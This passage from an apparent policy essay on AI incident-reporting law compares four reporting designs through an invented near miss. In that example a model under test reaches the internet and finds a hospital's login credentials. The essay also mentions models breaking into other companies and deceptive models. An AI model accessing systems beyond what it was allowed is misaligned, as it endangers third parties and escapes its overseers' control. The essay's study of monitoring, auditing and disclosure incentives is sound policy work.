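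A broader definition would bring in more reports of little value. If near misses really are 300 times as common as harmful events, ten harmful events a year would come with about 3,000 near misses. Duplicate rules add to the burden. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, across 22 agencies. Arnold and Llerena would keep most reports brief, let companies file many of them periodically, and allow regulators to stop requiring reports on types of incident they already understand well.

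The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected to SB 53 itself on similar grounds. It argued that the law made developers spend time on "hypothetical risks" rather than actual harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That argument has become harder to make because developers' models have since broken into other companies.

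Publication might also help attackers, since criminals can learn where to look from a report that describes an unpatched weakness. Wei and Heim distinguish this kind of security information, which can be risky to share, from information about safety hazards, which others need to learn from. But companies can usually patch a software flaw, and describing it is less dangerous once they have. This is a reason to warn affected companies first and delay publication, but not to keep the whole report secret forever.

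### One near miss under four designs

Suppose a faulty setting lets a model under test onto the internet, where it finds working login details for a hospital's records. The test ends before the model uses them. The developer's monitoring software flags the episode, and nobody outside the company knows about it. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the episode unless the model was deceptive in a way that showed a catastrophic risk.

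The comparison below applies each of the four designs to this incident, using invented figures. Publicity would cost the developer $50 million in lost contracts. The news has a 5 percent chance of getting out whatever the developer does, so silence has an expected cost of $2.5 million, plus 5 percent of any penalty for concealment. Writing a report and answering the regulator's questions costs $1 million. Finding and fixing the fault is worth $20 million to the developer because it prevents later accidents.

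If the regulator publishes the report immediately, reporting costs the developer $51 million, which is $48.5 million more than not reporting. A penalty for not reporting would have to exceed $970 million to make up the difference, because the developer has only a one in 20 chance of paying it.

If the regulator waits a year to publish the report, the news might cost the developer only $10 million, since the developer can show that it has fixed the fault. Reporting then costs $13 million on average, including the chance of an early leak. If the report stays confidential, reporting adds only $1 million of paperwork to the risk the developer already faces.

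Under a voluntary scheme, the developer faces no penalty for not reporting, so it needs an incentive to report. Protection from lawsuits would be enough if it saved the developer more than $20 million in the event of a leak.

| Design | Penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile | Developer's gain from finding the incident, if it then reports |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | $970 million | −$28.5 million |
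| Publication after a year | $210 million | $9.5 million |
| Confidential report, anonymised summary | $20 million | $19 million |
| Voluntary report | None, but legal protection worth $20 million | $20 million |

California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to deter concealment, even if reports are confidential. The developer would save $1 million by not reporting and face an expected fine of only $50,000. Concealment can have worse consequences than a fine, as it did for Cruise, but a company may not expect them. A fine on the EU's scale could reach $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. That would be enough to deter concealment if reports were confidential or published after a delay, but not if they were published immediately.

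Requiring the developer to publish every near miss it found would raise the penalty further. The developer would then lose $28.5 million by finding this one, so it would do better to switch off the monitoring software and leave the fault in place. Under the other designs, it still gains from monitoring.

Under confidential reporting, this near miss costs the developer only $1 million more than if nobody had noticed it. That gives the developer little extra reason to prevent the next one, unless the regulator reads the report and orders changes. Immediate publication gives the developer a much stronger reason, but only if it can't hide the incident or avoid finding it.

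Mandatory monitoring, with logs open to an outside auditor, would make both harder. If the auditor raised the chance of discovery from 5 to 50 percent, the penalty needed for immediate publication would fall from $970 million to $52 million. For confidential reports, it would fall from $20 million to $2 million, below New York's maximum for a repeat violation.
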